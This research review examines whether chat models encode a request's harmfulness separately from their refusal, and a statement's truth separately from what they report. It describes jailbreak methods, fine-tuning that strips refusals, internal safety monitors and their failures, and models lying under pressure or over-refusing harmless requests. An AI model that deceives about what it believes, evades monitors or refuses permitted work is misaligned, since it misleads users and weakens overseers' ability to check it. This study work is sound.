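# Whether language models encode harmfulness apart from refusal, and belief apart from truthful report

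## The two separations and the question they raise

A chat model is a language model that a developer has trained further to follow users' requests, refuse harmful ones and answer questions truthfully. Researchers with access to such a model can record the numbers it computes while producing an answer, and in two lines of work those numbers appear inconsistent with the answer. Some models accept a request that their internal activity represents as harmful, or refuse one that it represents as harmless. In other experiments, researchers can still read the truth of a statement from the internal activity of a model that is asserting the opposite. There is evidence that refusal depends on a step after the model judges whether a request is harmful, and that a person can remove this step without removing the judgment. It is not yet known whether honesty works the same way.

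Suppose a model refuses the question "How do I kill the lights in my room?" *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of this question as an example of a harmless instruction. Suppose also that the model's internal state marks the request as harmless. Then some computation between that judgment and the output, the output stage, produced a refusal anyway, perhaps because of the word "kill".

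Suppose a model told to lie says that Paris is not in France. If its internal state still encodes "Paris is in France" as true, then the judgment is "true", the output is a denial, and the output stage is whatever turned the judgment into the denial.

The two cases differ because a refusal uses much the same few phrases whatever the request was, while a lie depends on the fact it denies. Guessing on true-or-false questions would be right half the time, so a model that gets nearly all of them wrong on instruction needs the right answers about as much as a model that gets them all right. Reliable lying is therefore decent evidence that the model computes the truth somewhere, but it doesn't show where, or whether the model still represents the truth when it produces the answer.

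### Reading and changing an internal state

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token position, the model keeps a vector called the residual stream, a list of several thousand numbers. The model is a stack of layers, each of which adds to this vector in two steps. An attention step brings in information from earlier positions, and then a second step processes each position separately. Because attention can't draw on later positions, the vector at a given position can reflect only the text up to that point.

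The last instruction token is the final token of the user's request, and the first position where the model has processed the whole request. Chat software then adds a few formatting tokens before the answer begins, and the final one is called the last template token. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness is encoded most clearly at the last instruction token and refusal at the last template token.

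To find where a property sits, researchers often take two groups of prompts, average the vectors within each group, and subtract:

$$v = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{x \in A} h(x) \; - \; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} h(x)$$

Here $h(x)$ is the residual-stream vector for prompt $x$ at one chosen layer and position, $A$ might be a set of harmful requests, and $B$ a set of harmless ones. For truth, the groups would be true and false statements. The result $v$ is a direction. To see how far a new prompt lies along it, one takes the projection:

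$$p(x) = \frac{h(x) \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

In a toy case, each prompt is represented by two numbers instead of thousands. If the harmful prompts average (3, 1) and the harmless ones average (1, 1), then $v$ is (2, 0). A new prompt at (2.5, 4) has a projection of 2.5, which is above the midpoint of 2, so it falls on the harmful side. Its second number, 4, doesn't affect the result because both groups have the same average second number.

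A projection with a cutoff is a simple probe, a classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations. Other probes learn their weights by logistic regression, but most are still linear. The usual score for a probe is AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. If two harmful prompts score 2.5 and 1.8 and two harmless ones score 2.0 and 0.9, the harmful prompt scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. A value near 0 means that the probe separates the groups almost perfectly but with the labels reversed. We would expect this if a supposed truth probe actually tracked what the model was about to say, and the model then lied. AUROC also doesn't depend on the cutoff, so if every score rises by 10 in a new setting, the AUROC stays the same even though a monitor with a fixed cutoff stops working.

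Probes read the vector without changing it, while steering and ablation change it as the model runs. Steering adds a multiple of $v$ to the vector, which roughly tests whether a push along that direction is enough to change the model's behavior. Ablation removes something from the vector, such as the component along $v$, which turns (2.5, 4) into (0, 4). Later layers can then no longer use that component to tell harmful from harmless, so ablation roughly tests whether the behavior depends on the direction. Neither test is reliable by default, because a large enough intervention can break the model's output.

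### Decoding, independence and removal

Discussions of this work often run together three claims that need different evidence.

The weakest claim is that a probe can decode the judgment, which requires only that the information is present in the activations. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of tracks in the snow. A person can learn about the local wildlife from them, but it would be a mistake to think that the snow knows about it. Similarly, a probe may pick up information that no later layer uses.

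A stronger claim is that the model's judgment and its output vary independently. Testing this requires harmful requests that the model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses. If the data contain only refused harmful requests and accepted harmless ones, the labels "harmful" and "refused" match on every example, so the results cannot show which one the probe has learned. This problem is called aliasing. For honesty, the test requires true statements that the model denies and false ones that it affirms. Experimenters can produce these on demand by instructing the model to lie, which is a large part of why they use such instructions.

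The strongest claim is that if the output stage is removed, the judgment remains and the model still uses it. For refusal, this would mean a model that complies with a dangerous request but still answers correctly when asked whether the request could cause harm. If the judgment were still readable but no longer affected anything the model did, it would be closer to a passive trace, like tracks in the snow.

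It is less obvious what removal would mean for honesty, because researchers could remove either a truth-telling step or a lying step. Without the truth-telling step, a model should assert falsehoods about Paris but still direct a traveler correctly to the French capital. If the lying step were removed instead, the model should answer truthfully whatever the prompt demands. Success in one experiment would not guarantee success in the other.

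*When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) shows how easily the claims blur. Long, Fu and colleagues found that linear probes could predict a model's "True" or "False" answer whether its instructions were truthful, neutral or deceptive. They inferred that the factual signal is preserved and that later layers switch the answer. But the probes showed only that the model's answer can be decoded from its activations. The inference is about how the model routes information internally, which Long and colleagues acknowledge their probes cannot causally prove.

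### Why it matters whether the output stage is removable

If safe behavior is a thin stage on top of an intact judgment of what is harmful or true, then it is easy to remove, because someone could find and disable that stage without retraining the judgment. But the judgment would remain available for monitoring. Zhao and colleagues built such a monitor from the harmfulness signal, and in most of their tests it matched or outperformed a dedicated safety classifier.

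Monitoring a model's internal judgment of harmfulness is mostly useful for hosted models. A company that runs a model on its own servers can read that judgment on every request. Once the weights are public, whoever removes the refusals also decides whether to run the monitor, and probably won't.

If instead the judgment changes along with the output, both conclusions reverse. Making a model dishonest would then mean damaging or rewriting what it encodes about the world, which is likely to reduce its capability somewhat. A monitor would also miss exactly the cases it was meant to catch.

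There is a further reason to look inside a model when studying honesty. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove that training on behavior alone cannot guarantee an honest system, even when all the feedback during training is correct. Their example is a model that learns to label code as correct or faulty from a human engineer's verdicts. Training could produce a model that reports whether it thinks the code works, or one that predicts what the engineer would say. Both would score perfectly in training and differ only on bugs too subtle for the engineer to catch. The theorem assumes that the training method does not favor any one of several equally capable systems, so it does not rule out a guarantee from methods that do. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability methods, which examine a model's internals, to provide feedback.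 That would require an internal signal of the model's belief that stays the same when its report changes.

### Honesty, accuracy and the MASK benchmark

A speaker can say something false without lying. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. When he repeats one of their rare wrong calls, he is honest but mistaken. A model can also give a true answer dishonestly. For example, if it wrongly encodes Sydney as the capital of Australia and is instructed to lie, it might answer "Canberra".

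A model's report is honest if it matches what the model believes, and accurate if it matches the world. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) argues that many benchmarks that claim to measure honesty measure accuracy instead, so a model can improve on them just by learning more facts. MASK is meant to separate the two. It contains 1,500 examples, each built around a proposition with a known answer, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. One prompt gives the model an incentive to state something false. Other prompts ask about the same proposition neutrally three times, and yes-or-no propositions get two more indirect questions. A second language model extracts the claim from each response, and a program compares the claims.

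Ren and colleagues treat neutral answers that agree as the model's belief, and count a statement under pressure that contradicts that belief as a lie. They label inconsistent neutral answers "no belief" and do not score those cases as lies. Accuracy compares the belief with the known answer, so it is in effect the accuracy of what the model says without pressure.

None of the 30 models tested was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases. Grok 2 lied in 63% of cases, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. These models date from early 2025 or before, so the rates are out of date. Among 27 of the models, those trained with more compute tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but less honest (−0.60).

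I would not put much weight on small differences in these scores. The automated pipeline agreed with hand labels on 86.4% of 150 validation examples. Evasion does not count as lying, so a model that dodged every question would get a perfect honesty score. Ren and colleagues' definition of lying also includes an intent to mislead, but they build that intent into the scenarios and do not check for it in each case.

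The main limitation here is that MASK infers the belief from a separate conversation, without pressure. It can show that the model's reports differ across prompts, but not what the model encodes when it states the falsehood. The pressure may have changed only the report, or it may have changed the judgment too. Ren and colleagues tried to rule out the second possibility by excluding prompts that offer supposed new evidence. They also asked GPT-4o afterwards, with the pressure removed, whether it had lied, and its self-reports agreed with the benchmark's labels in 83.6% of cases. This helps, but the self-reports also came after the original statement, in response to a different question.

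### What "belief" can mean for a language model

For these experiments, "belief" can mean only a truth judgment that a probe can read from internal states and that stays stable across contexts. Having a belief in this sense implies nothing about consciousness. The word is still contentious. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) lists Li and Etchemendy, and Bender and colleagues, among those deeply sceptical of attributing mental states to language models, and cites a book-length defense of doing so.

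Part of the disagreement is about what belief requires. Hofweber and colleagues grant, for the sake of argument, that models represent the world, but object that representing something is not enough for believing it. A belief is defective if it is false, whereas a daydream is not. The internal states of a model trained only to predict text serve to predict text, so a false representation that helps with this is not defective. They conclude that purely pre-trained models do not generally have beliefs, but that models fine-tuned for truthfulness might. Most chat models have had such fine-tuning. They also note that their measure of a model's confidence uses its yes-or-no answers, so it fails for a model that can answer contrary to what it believes. They leave open whether anyone can make sense of belief independently of the text a model produces, as researchers using internal probes attempt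 to do.

Others treat belief as a matter of predicting behavior. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked each of nine models 16 differently worded questions about the same uncertain fact, such as whether a patient has kidney disease. They tested whether a single inferred number, the degree of belief, could predict answers they had held back. For highly capable models, it ranked cases correctly about 80 to 95% of the time (the measure generalizes AUROC), but it did much worse for weaker models. Smolin and Wilder concede that a sceptic could accept these results and still deny that the models believe anything. But the results suggest that the narrow notion of belief is at least useful for recent models.

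The stability requirement is harder to meet under pressure. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, argued with models over several turns about facts as basic as the capital of Spain. Some models agreed that it was Barcelona after the user claimed that the two of them were friends and that friends trust each other. Sokol and colleagues take this as evidence that the facts they tested are not core beliefs for these models, but they say it does not establish what happened internally. The transcript would look the same whether the model had lost the judgment that Madrid is the capital or had kept it and changed only its report.

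## How researchers separated harmfulness from refusal

Like a false answer, a refusal doesn't show why the model gave it. The model may have judged the request harmful or reacted to something in its wording. Zhao and colleagues tried to distinguish these cases by comparing what a model encodes at the end of a request with what it encodes just before it answers. They used the chat versions of three open models: Llama 2 (7 billion parameters), Llama 3 (8 billion), and Qwen2 (7 billion).

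Zhao and colleagues chose these two positions after finding that formatting affects refusal. When they deleted the template tokens, the formatting that normally follows a request, refusals on AdvBench, a standard collection of plainly harmful requests, fell from 100% to 85.3% for Llama 2, from 98% to 81.3% for Qwen2, and from 96% to 58.9% for Llama 3. The deleted tokens contain no information about the request, so Zhao and colleagues guessed that a model registers harmfulness by the end of the request but forms much of its refusal while it processes the template. Another possible explanation is that developers train chat models to answer after the template, so without it a model may continue the text, as it would have done before chat training. The drop in refusals was therefore a reason to examine the two positions separately, but not strong evidence for the guess.

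### Four groups of requests

The cases that avoid aliasing are a model's mistakes: the harmful requests that it accepts and the harmless ones that it refuses.

Zhao and colleagues searched XSTest for harmless requests that the models refuse. XSTest is a set of prompts that includes innocent uses of words such as "kill" and "strangle". Harmful requests that the models accept were harder to find, because the models refuse almost everything in AdvBench. Many came from Sorry-Bench, which covers 44 kinds of unsafe request, including some that models often fulfill.

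The two groups that the models handled correctly served as reference points. At each layer, Zhao and colleagues computed the mean vector of the refused harmful requests and the mean vector of the accepted harmless ones. Any other request, with vector $h$, then gets the score

$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{accepted harmless}})$$

The cosine measures how closely two vectors point the same way, regardless of their lengths. It is 1 when they are parallel and 0 when they are at right angles. Suppose the refused harmful requests average (3, 1) and the accepted harmless ones (1, 3). A new request at (2, 1) has a cosine of 0.99 with the first mean and 0.71 with the second, so its score is the difference, 0.28. A positive score places it with the refused harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues put the boundary at zero but acknowledge that the right one may lie elsewhere.

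At the last instruction token, the harmful requests that the models accepted and the harmless ones they refused were grouped by harmfulness. The accepted harmful requests had positive scores on average and the refused harmless ones had negative scores, in all three models and across most layers. At the last template token, both kinds of mistake were instead grouped with requests that had received the same response. This grouping appeared in early layers in Llama 3 and Qwen2 but only in later layers in Llama 2. Zhao and colleagues also checked the positions between these two tokens and just before them. The last instruction token was the only position where both kinds of mistake were grouped by harmfulness in all three models.

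Individual requests varied more than these averages. Zhao and colleagues gave each request a single harmfulness score by averaging its scores at the last instruction token over all layers. On Llama 2, the refused harmless requests scored clearly below zero, while many, but not all, of the accepted harmful requests scored above zero.

The group of refused harmless requests was probably very small. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of how often models refuse, found that Llama-3-8B refused 4.22% of the safe prompts in XSTest and Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.44%. XSTest has only a few hundred prompts, so similar rates would yield at most about twenty refused prompts for Llama and one or two for Qwen. Zhao and colleagues later report that their classifier got 78.5% of the refused harmless prompts right on Llama 3 and 91.6% on Qwen2, which would be consistent with 11 correct out of 14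 and 11 out of 12.

Zhao and colleagues note in an appendix that accepted harmful requests were easier to find for the last instruction token, because the models accept more harmful requests when the template is missing. If they defined acceptance differently at the two positions, they were not comparing exactly the same requests. Some of the accepted requests at the last instruction token would then also have come from the same collections as the refused ones, which could make accepted and refused requests look alike for reasons unrelated to harm.

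### Steering with two directions

Grouping shows what a position encodes, but not whether the model uses that information. To test this, Zhao and colleagues computed two directions. The harmfulness direction is the mean activation for harmful requests minus the mean for harmless ones, taken at the last instruction token. The refusal direction is the mean for refused requests minus the mean for accepted ones, taken at the last template token. The researchers then added each direction to the activations for harmless requests, one layer at a time, and counted the responses that contained stock refusal phrases.

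On Llama 3, adding the harmfulness direction at layer 9 made the model refuse 94% of harmless requests, and adding the refusal direction at layer 11 made it refuse all of them. On Llama 2 and Qwen2, the harmfulness direction caused far fewer refusals than the refusal direction did. Zhao and colleagues speculate that models refuse partly based on harmfulness, but that the harmfulness signal isn't always enough to cause a refusal. This could be because a separate stage after the harmfulness judgment produces the refusal, or because the harmfulness direction captures only part of the judgment.

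The two directions had an average cosine of about 0.1 on Llama 2. For comparison, activations had an average cosine with the refusal direction of 0.57 for requests the model refused and −0.14 for requests it accepted. But an average over layers can hide differences between them. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) computed both directions at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B, a later version of the Llama 3 model. The cosine peaked around layer 12, where they describe the directions as entangled, and was lowest between layers 20 and 28. In the earlier experiments, steering worked best at layers 9 and 11. Steering therefore seems to change behavior most in roughly the layers where the two directions are most similar, which makes the low average weaker evidence that they are separate than it first appears.

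The separation seems to exist beyond the three original models. Chua and colleagues found the same structure in five model families, and the layers that best separated the directions in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model were at about the same relative depth as in the 8-billion one. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.16 between the two directions in GPT-OSS, an open-weight model trained to reason before it answers. These results partly address Zhao and colleagues' stated concern that their results might not hold for larger models. They had offered their work only as an existence proof that a model can encode harmfulness separately from refusal, and they allowed that the two could be interleaved in other ways.

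### The reply inversion test

Because both directions cause refusals, counting refusals cannot separate them. Zhao and colleagues needed a task in which judging a request harmful should lead the model to agree instead of refuse. They appended a question to a request, asking whether the prompt could cause harm, and instructed the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. The right answer is "No" for the question about killing the lights and "Certainly" for a request to help with a crime.

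If the harmfulness direction represents the model's judgment that a request is harmful, adding it to the question about the lights should flip the answer from "No" to "Certainly". If the refusal direction only makes words of refusal more likely, adding it should leave the answer at "No". Both predictions held on Qwen2. With harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction flipped the answer from "Certainly" to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

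Llama 3 gave similar results, though with a differently worded question. Zhao and colleagues had to adapt the wording to each model because the models sometimes ignored the question and responded to the original request. They also repeated the test with directions taken from neighboring token positions. On Qwen2 and Llama 3, the direction from the last instruction token had the strongest effect.

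The opposite effects are good evidence that the two directions are different. They are weaker evidence that the refusal direction doesn't affect the model's judgment of harmfulness, because in both comparisons it pushes the model toward the answer it would have given anyway. Adding the refusal direction favors "No" where "No" is already correct. Subtracting it favors "Certainly", as Zhao and colleagues observed with harmless requests, and "Certainly" is already correct for harmful requests. So if the refusal direction also shifted the judgment a little, its effect on word choice could have hidden the shift.

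In the main test, Zhao and colleagues applied the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the appended question, but applied the refusal direction to every token of the prompt, including the template. They did so because the refusal direction had almost no effect on Qwen2's answers when they applied it only to the request. This less prominent result is better evidence because it allows a fairer comparison: when both directions are applied only to the request, only the harmfulness direction changes the answers much. It remains unclear whether a direction taken from the template would have much effect when added elsewhere.

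*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* later tried to repeat the test, with mixed results. Adding a harmfulness direction flipped 33% of Qwen2.5-14B's answers and, initially, 23% of Llama-3.1-8B's. In a stricter version that used random directions of the same size for comparison, the harmfulness direction flipped none of Llama's answers and, if anything, pushed them toward "safe". The paper's causal claim therefore depends on the Qwen result.

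The test also assumes that the model reports its judgment truthfully. Zhao and colleagues ask the model for its judgment, and if the answer changes from "No" to "Certainly", they infer that the judgment has changed. But if a model encoded a request as harmful and had learned to describe all requests as safe, steering its judgment would leave the answer at "No", and the test would wrongly suggest that the direction has nothing to do with harmfulness. The opposite error could occur if a direction made a model more likely to say "Certainly" to questions about safety without changing anything it encodes about the request.

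This assumption is fairly safe for refusal, because nothing in the prompt encourages the model to misdescribe the request, and the unsteered models generally gave the right answers. The same design would be circular for honesty. Asking a lying model "Is this statement true?" couldn't show whether it still judges the statement to be true, because the experiment is supposed to test whether the model's answers are truthful.

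### Harmfulness differs by category

The models appear to have several harmfulness directions. Zhao and colleagues computed separate harmfulness and refusal directions for different categories of harmful request and compared them across categories. On Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those of the other categories, while the corresponding refusal direction averaged 0.89. The refusal direction is thus much the same whatever the model is refusing, which makes sense because refusals use similar stock phrases.

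The differences also affected behavior in the reply inversion test. Zhao and colleagues took requests from the hate, harassment and violence category and tried to make Qwen2 call them harmless. Qwen2 answered "No" every time when they subtracted either that category's own harmfulness direction or the one for adult content. It answered "No" only 32% of the time when they subtracted the direction for political campaigning, and 52% of the time when they subtracted the average direction over all categories.

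The harmfulness signal's greater variation across categories supports the separation, because a signal that only anticipated refusal should be as uniform as the refusal signal. The variation also means that a judgment of harmfulness is less like a single yes-or-no variable than the two-direction picture suggests. A direction fitted to one kind of harm may fail to detect another kind entirely.

### Jailbreaks and Latent Guard

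A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model accept a request it would normally refuse. Zhao and colleagues studied three types: optimized nonsense text added to a request, persuasive rewording, and ready-made scenarios that a user inserts the request into. Successful jailbreaks generally lowered the refusal score, which they computed like the harmfulness score but at the last template token. With the nonsense text and the scenarios, the harmfulness score sometimes stayed high. Persuasive rewording sometimes made it negative, meaning the model no longer encoded the request as harmful.

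Chua and colleagues found that attacks on Llama-3.1-8B affected the two signals in even more varied ways. Giving the model a persona suppressed the refusal signal but not the harmfulness signal, while disguising a request as code suppressed both. Iterative rewording suppressed the harmfulness signal, and the model complied even though the refusal signal was active before it answered. In the persona and rewording attacks, both signals were strong while the model wrote its harmful response, but it did not switch to refusing.

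Zhao and colleagues used the harmfulness signal to build a monitor called Latent Guard. It calculates the harmfulness score from the model's own activations and flags a request if the score is above zero. They needed only 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples to compute the reference means. They compared Latent Guard with Llama Guard 3, a separate 8-billion-parameter model trained to classify content as safe or unsafe. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each classified correctly, with Latent Guard first.

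| Type of prompt | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak: added nonsense text | 100.0 / 100.0 | 91.0 / 99.2 | 100.0 / 97.8 |
| Jailbreak: persuasion | 41.6 / 0.0 | 65.0 / 6.8 | 75.0 / 17.8 |
| Jailbreak: ready-made scenario | 100.0 / 76.0 | 100.0 / 50.0 | 53.5 / 91.4 |
| Harmless but refused | 100.0 / 84.4 | 78.5 / 50.0 | 91.6 / 50.0 |
| Harmful but accepted | 93.9 / 45.5 | 59.3 / 37.3 | 54.6 / 59.4 |

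Latent Guard did better in eleven of the fifteen comparisons and tied in one. It did worse on nonsense text with Llama 3, and on ready-made scenarios and accepted harmful requests with Qwen2. On the scenarios, it scored only 53.5%, against 91.4%.

The last row matters most for the scientific claim. The model accepted these plain harmful requests, so they should be the clearest cases of a model encoding harmfulness but responding wrongly. They are on Llama 2, but on Llama 3 and Qwen2 the score marked only 59.3% and 54.6% of them as harmful. The group's average score can be positive even when nearly half of its requests fall on the harmless side. Zero may be the wrong boundary. Or these models may accept many Sorry-Bench requests because they do not encode them as harmful, whatever the benchmark's label, in which case the response is consistent with the encoding.

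Zhao and colleagues conclude in the abstract of the NeurIPS 2025 version that models' understanding of harmfulness is more robust than their refusal decisions. The table cannot establish this because it includes only prompts on which the model's response was wrong. The refusal decision would therefore score 0% in every row, and almost any other signal would look better. A fair comparison would also count the prompts on which the model responded correctly but the harmfulness score was wrong.

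Latent Guard also did badly on unfamiliar material. On a moderation dataset from OpenAI, it recognized between 20% and 53% of the unsafe examples in each category with Qwen2 or Llama 3, while Llama Guard 3 recognized between 50% and 94%. Adding a small number of examples from the relevant categories, about 50 in the case Zhao and colleagues describe, raised Latent Guard's rate to between 83% and 96%. On the ToxicChat dataset, Latent Guard found about a third of the unsafe messages with Qwen2 or Llama 3, and Llama Guard 3 found 47.2%. With Llama 2, Latent Guard found 72.7% but also flagged most of the safe messages.

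Zhao and colleagues attribute the failures to a narrow set of reference examples. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) suggests a more worrying explanation. It reports that probes for malicious prompts tend to learn trigger words and the typical phrasing of instructions, and that simple counts of word sequences perform about as well as the probes. Most of the text in the moderation dataset is not clearly a request, so a probe that had learned the phrasing of harmful instructions would likely fail on it. The XSTest results are evidence against this explanation, because the prompts contain alarming words but the harmfulness score placed most of the refused ones on the harmless side. A detector of trigger words should have placed them on the harmful side. Neither result rules out that the score reflects both meaning and surface patterns.

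### Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests

A person with a model's weights can train it further to stop refusing. Zhao and colleagues tested whether this also changes the model's judgment of harmfulness. They trained on 50 to 400 examples, each pairing a harmful request with a compliant response. They generated the responses by steering the model itself against the refusal direction, and they computed the training error only on the responses.

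The fine-tuned model accepted harmful requests that were not in its training data. Its harmfulness score for these requests at the last instruction token barely changed, even with the largest number of training examples, so Latent Guard would still have flagged them. This is probably the most direct evidence in the work that training can change a model's response while leaving its judgment of harmfulness readable. However, it covers only one narrow form of training, and heavier retraining could give a different result.

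The refusal signal also survived fine-tuning, which complicates the finding. Zhao and colleagues compared harmful requests that the fine-tuned model now accepted with harmless ones it also accepted, this time at the last template token. The difference between the two means still worked as a refusal direction. When they added it to harmless requests, the model refused many of them, though the effect weakened slightly as the number of training examples grew.

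Activations at this position still differed between the two groups even though the model accepted both, which would not be expected if they simply recorded the coming response. The fine-tuned model still seems to have carried a refusal signal that no longer led it to refuse. The output stage for refusal therefore probably includes more than the refusal direction. At least part of what the training changed may come after that signal, in how the model turns it into words.

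### Over-refusal as a partial check

In the original experiments, the harmfulness score was clearly correct for only one kind of mistake, over-refusal, in which a model rejects harmless requests. But the samples for over-refusal were also the smallest. Later studies of over-refusal used more prompts and other models, so they provide a partial check on this result.

Several papers report that refusal can depend more on wording than on what a user is asking for. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces over-refusal to harmless phrases that appeared in harmful training requests, such as ordinary expressions of asking for help. Models refused these phrases less often the less they resembled the original training requests. *Which Words a Model Fears* (Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, 2026) replaced a single word with a harmless synonym in benign prompts that a model had refused. Across eight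 models, this lowered the refusal rate by 3 to 28 percentage points, while replacing an unimportant word changed it by at most 2 points.

The same study appended alarming words to prompts and compared their effect with that of neutral words. At the appended word, which is roughly where Zhao and colleagues read harmfulness, the change in activations was mostly specific to the word and barely predicted whether the model would refuse. Just before the answer, different alarming words shifted the activations in a common direction, and the size of the shift predicted refusal. Adding this direction raised refusals in all eight models, and subtracting it lowered them. These results fit a refusal signal that forms mainly after the request ends.

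In a test with the most potent words, 98.6% of the refusals addressed the appended word as part of the user's request. The model may have judged the prompt to be a different, more harmful request and refused for that reason, so the result does not show that its judgment of harmfulness stayed the same.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, concluded almost the opposite of Zhao and colleagues. They trained probes to distinguish malicious prompts from benign ones in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, then applied them to 100 prompts known to cause over-refusal. The probes mostly classified these prompts as malicious, and the researchers inferred that the models cannot tell them apart from malicious ones. But they read the activations at the last token of the input, where Zhao and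 colleagues would expect the signal to follow refusal. If the models refused most of the malicious prompts in training, the probes could have learned to detect refusal instead of malice. The result fits both accounts, and probing at the last instruction token would have helped to choose between them.

Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, also used the final token but got a different result. They gave Llama-3.1-8B ordinary tasks, such as translation or sentiment analysis, on text that was sometimes sensitive. When the model wrongly refused a prompt, its activations stayed close to those for accepted prompts for the same task and did not move into the region of refused harmful requests. This supports the idea that the model represents wrongly refused requests differently from refused harmful ones. It fits less well with the claim that activations at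 the end of the template group by whether the model refuses or complies.

The two results may be compatible, because one measures the overall distance between activations and the other measures which side of a probe's boundary they fall on. Prompts for the same task share much of their wording, so their activations will be close overall, but a refused prompt can still lie on the "refuse" side of the boundary. Maskey and colleagues also found that the distinction was much clearer in Llama than in the other models they tried. In their larger dataset, the average direction for over-refusal had a cosine of 0.67 with the direction for refusing harmful prompts on Llama-3.1-8B, but 0.90 on Gemma-3-4B, which means that Gemma represents wrongful and justified refusals similarly.

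A better test would compute the harmfulness score at both positions for many harmless prompts that current models refuse. Large collections of such prompts now exist, so the test would no longer depend on the dozen or so XSTest prompts that Llama 3 or Qwen2 refuses.

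## How researchers separated belief from report in instructed lies

Researchers can instruct a model to lie about any fact it knows, so honesty experiments don't have to rely on the model's mistakes. They use a two-by-two design that crosses true and false statements with truthful and false answers.

| Statement | Answer when truthful | Answer when lying |
|---|---|---|
| "Paris is in France" | "True" | "False" |
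| "Paris is in Japan" | "False" | "True" |

The answers reverse between the columns while the facts stay the same. An internal signal for truth should therefore be the same for "Paris is in France" in both columns, while a signal for the coming answer should reverse.

### Early work on truth signals

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained a small neural network to label statements true or false from a language model's activations. They used two models with about 7 billion parameters each. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), Azaria and Mitchell trained the classifier on five topics at a time and tested it on a sixth.

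The classifier was accurate, but it was trained on models reading true and false sentences that the researchers supplied. Reading a false sentence isn't lying, so despite the paper's title, the training data contained no lies. The training sentences were also all affirmative, and Levinstein and Herrmann later showed that the classifier failed on negated ones, as Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler recount in *Truth is Universal* (2024). A classifier that had learned only how closely "Paris" and "France" are associated would fail in the same way, because the words are just as closely associated in "Paris is not in France".

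Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, built sets of simple statements in which the more plausible statements are not always the true ones. In their negated sentences about cities, for example, the statements to which Llama 2 assigned higher probability tended to be false. Probes trained to detect probable text did worse than chance on some of these sets. Probes trained to detect truth did much better. In the two larger Llama 2 models, truth probes trained only on number comparisons scored above 95% on translations of Spanish words.

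The researchers swapped activations between two prompts to find where a model stores this information. One prompt ended with the false claim that Chicago is in Canada, the other with the true claim that Toronto is. If copying a vector from the second prompt into the first makes the model more likely to answer "TRUE", that vector carries information that the model uses. The vectors that had this effect were at the city's name, the position just before the answer, the last word of the statement, and the punctuation after it. These last two positions are roughly where Zhao and colleagues later found that models encode a request's harmfulness.

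Marks and Tegmark then steered the model at these positions, using the difference between the mean activations for true and false statements. They measured the effect on false statements as

$$\text{effect} = \frac{D_{\text{steered false}} - D_{\text{false}}}{D_{\text{true}} - D_{\text{false}}}$$

where $D$ is the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE". Suppose $D$ is normally −0.6 for false statements and 0.8 for true ones, and steering raises the false ones to 0.59. The effect is then 1.19/1.4, or 0.85, where 1 would mean that the model treats false statements exactly like true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, a direction computed from city sentences and their negations had an effect of 0.85 on false Spanish translations, and of 0.97 in the opposite experiment on true ones. A direction for probable text also had effects of 0.70 and 0.54, which Marks and Tegmark could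 not explain. Truth and probability happen to agree closely on the translations, so the test was a poor one for separating them.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers one explanation for why a model trained to predict text would encode truth. If true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false statements near other false ones, then recognizing which kind of text it is reading helps a model predict what comes next. The paper's one-layer toy model first memorized individual facts and only later learned to separate true statements from false ones.

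None of this work examined what happens to a model's judgment when the model gives a false answer, and Marks and Tegmark explicitly exclude deception from their definition of truth. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, came closer to doing so. They gave models classification examples with consistently wrong labels, such as "beet: sport", and then a new item to classify. They applied the model's final output step to the activations of a middle layer to see what the model would have answered at that point. This technique, called the logit lens, needs no trained probe.

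Up to a certain layer, accuracy was about the same whether the examples in the prompt had right or wrong labels. After that layer, accuracy rose with right labels and fell with wrong ones. In the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, the split came between layers 13 and 14 on nearly every dataset. With wrong labels, GPT-J classified 37.4% of items correctly. This rose to 47.7% when Halawi and colleagues zeroed out all layers after the 16th. Removing five late attention heads, components that copied the wrong labels from the examples, closed 38.9% of the accuracy gap between the two kinds of prompt on average.

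So the middle layers encoded a better answer than the model's final output. But GPT-J reached 65.5% with correct labels, so cutting the late layers recovered only a little over a third of the drop caused by incorrect labels. In the larger GPT-NeoX, the gain was less than one percentage point. This also probably doesn't count as lying, because a model given many examples like "beet: sport" could reasonably infer that "sport" is the label for vegetables in this exercise.

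### Instructions to lie

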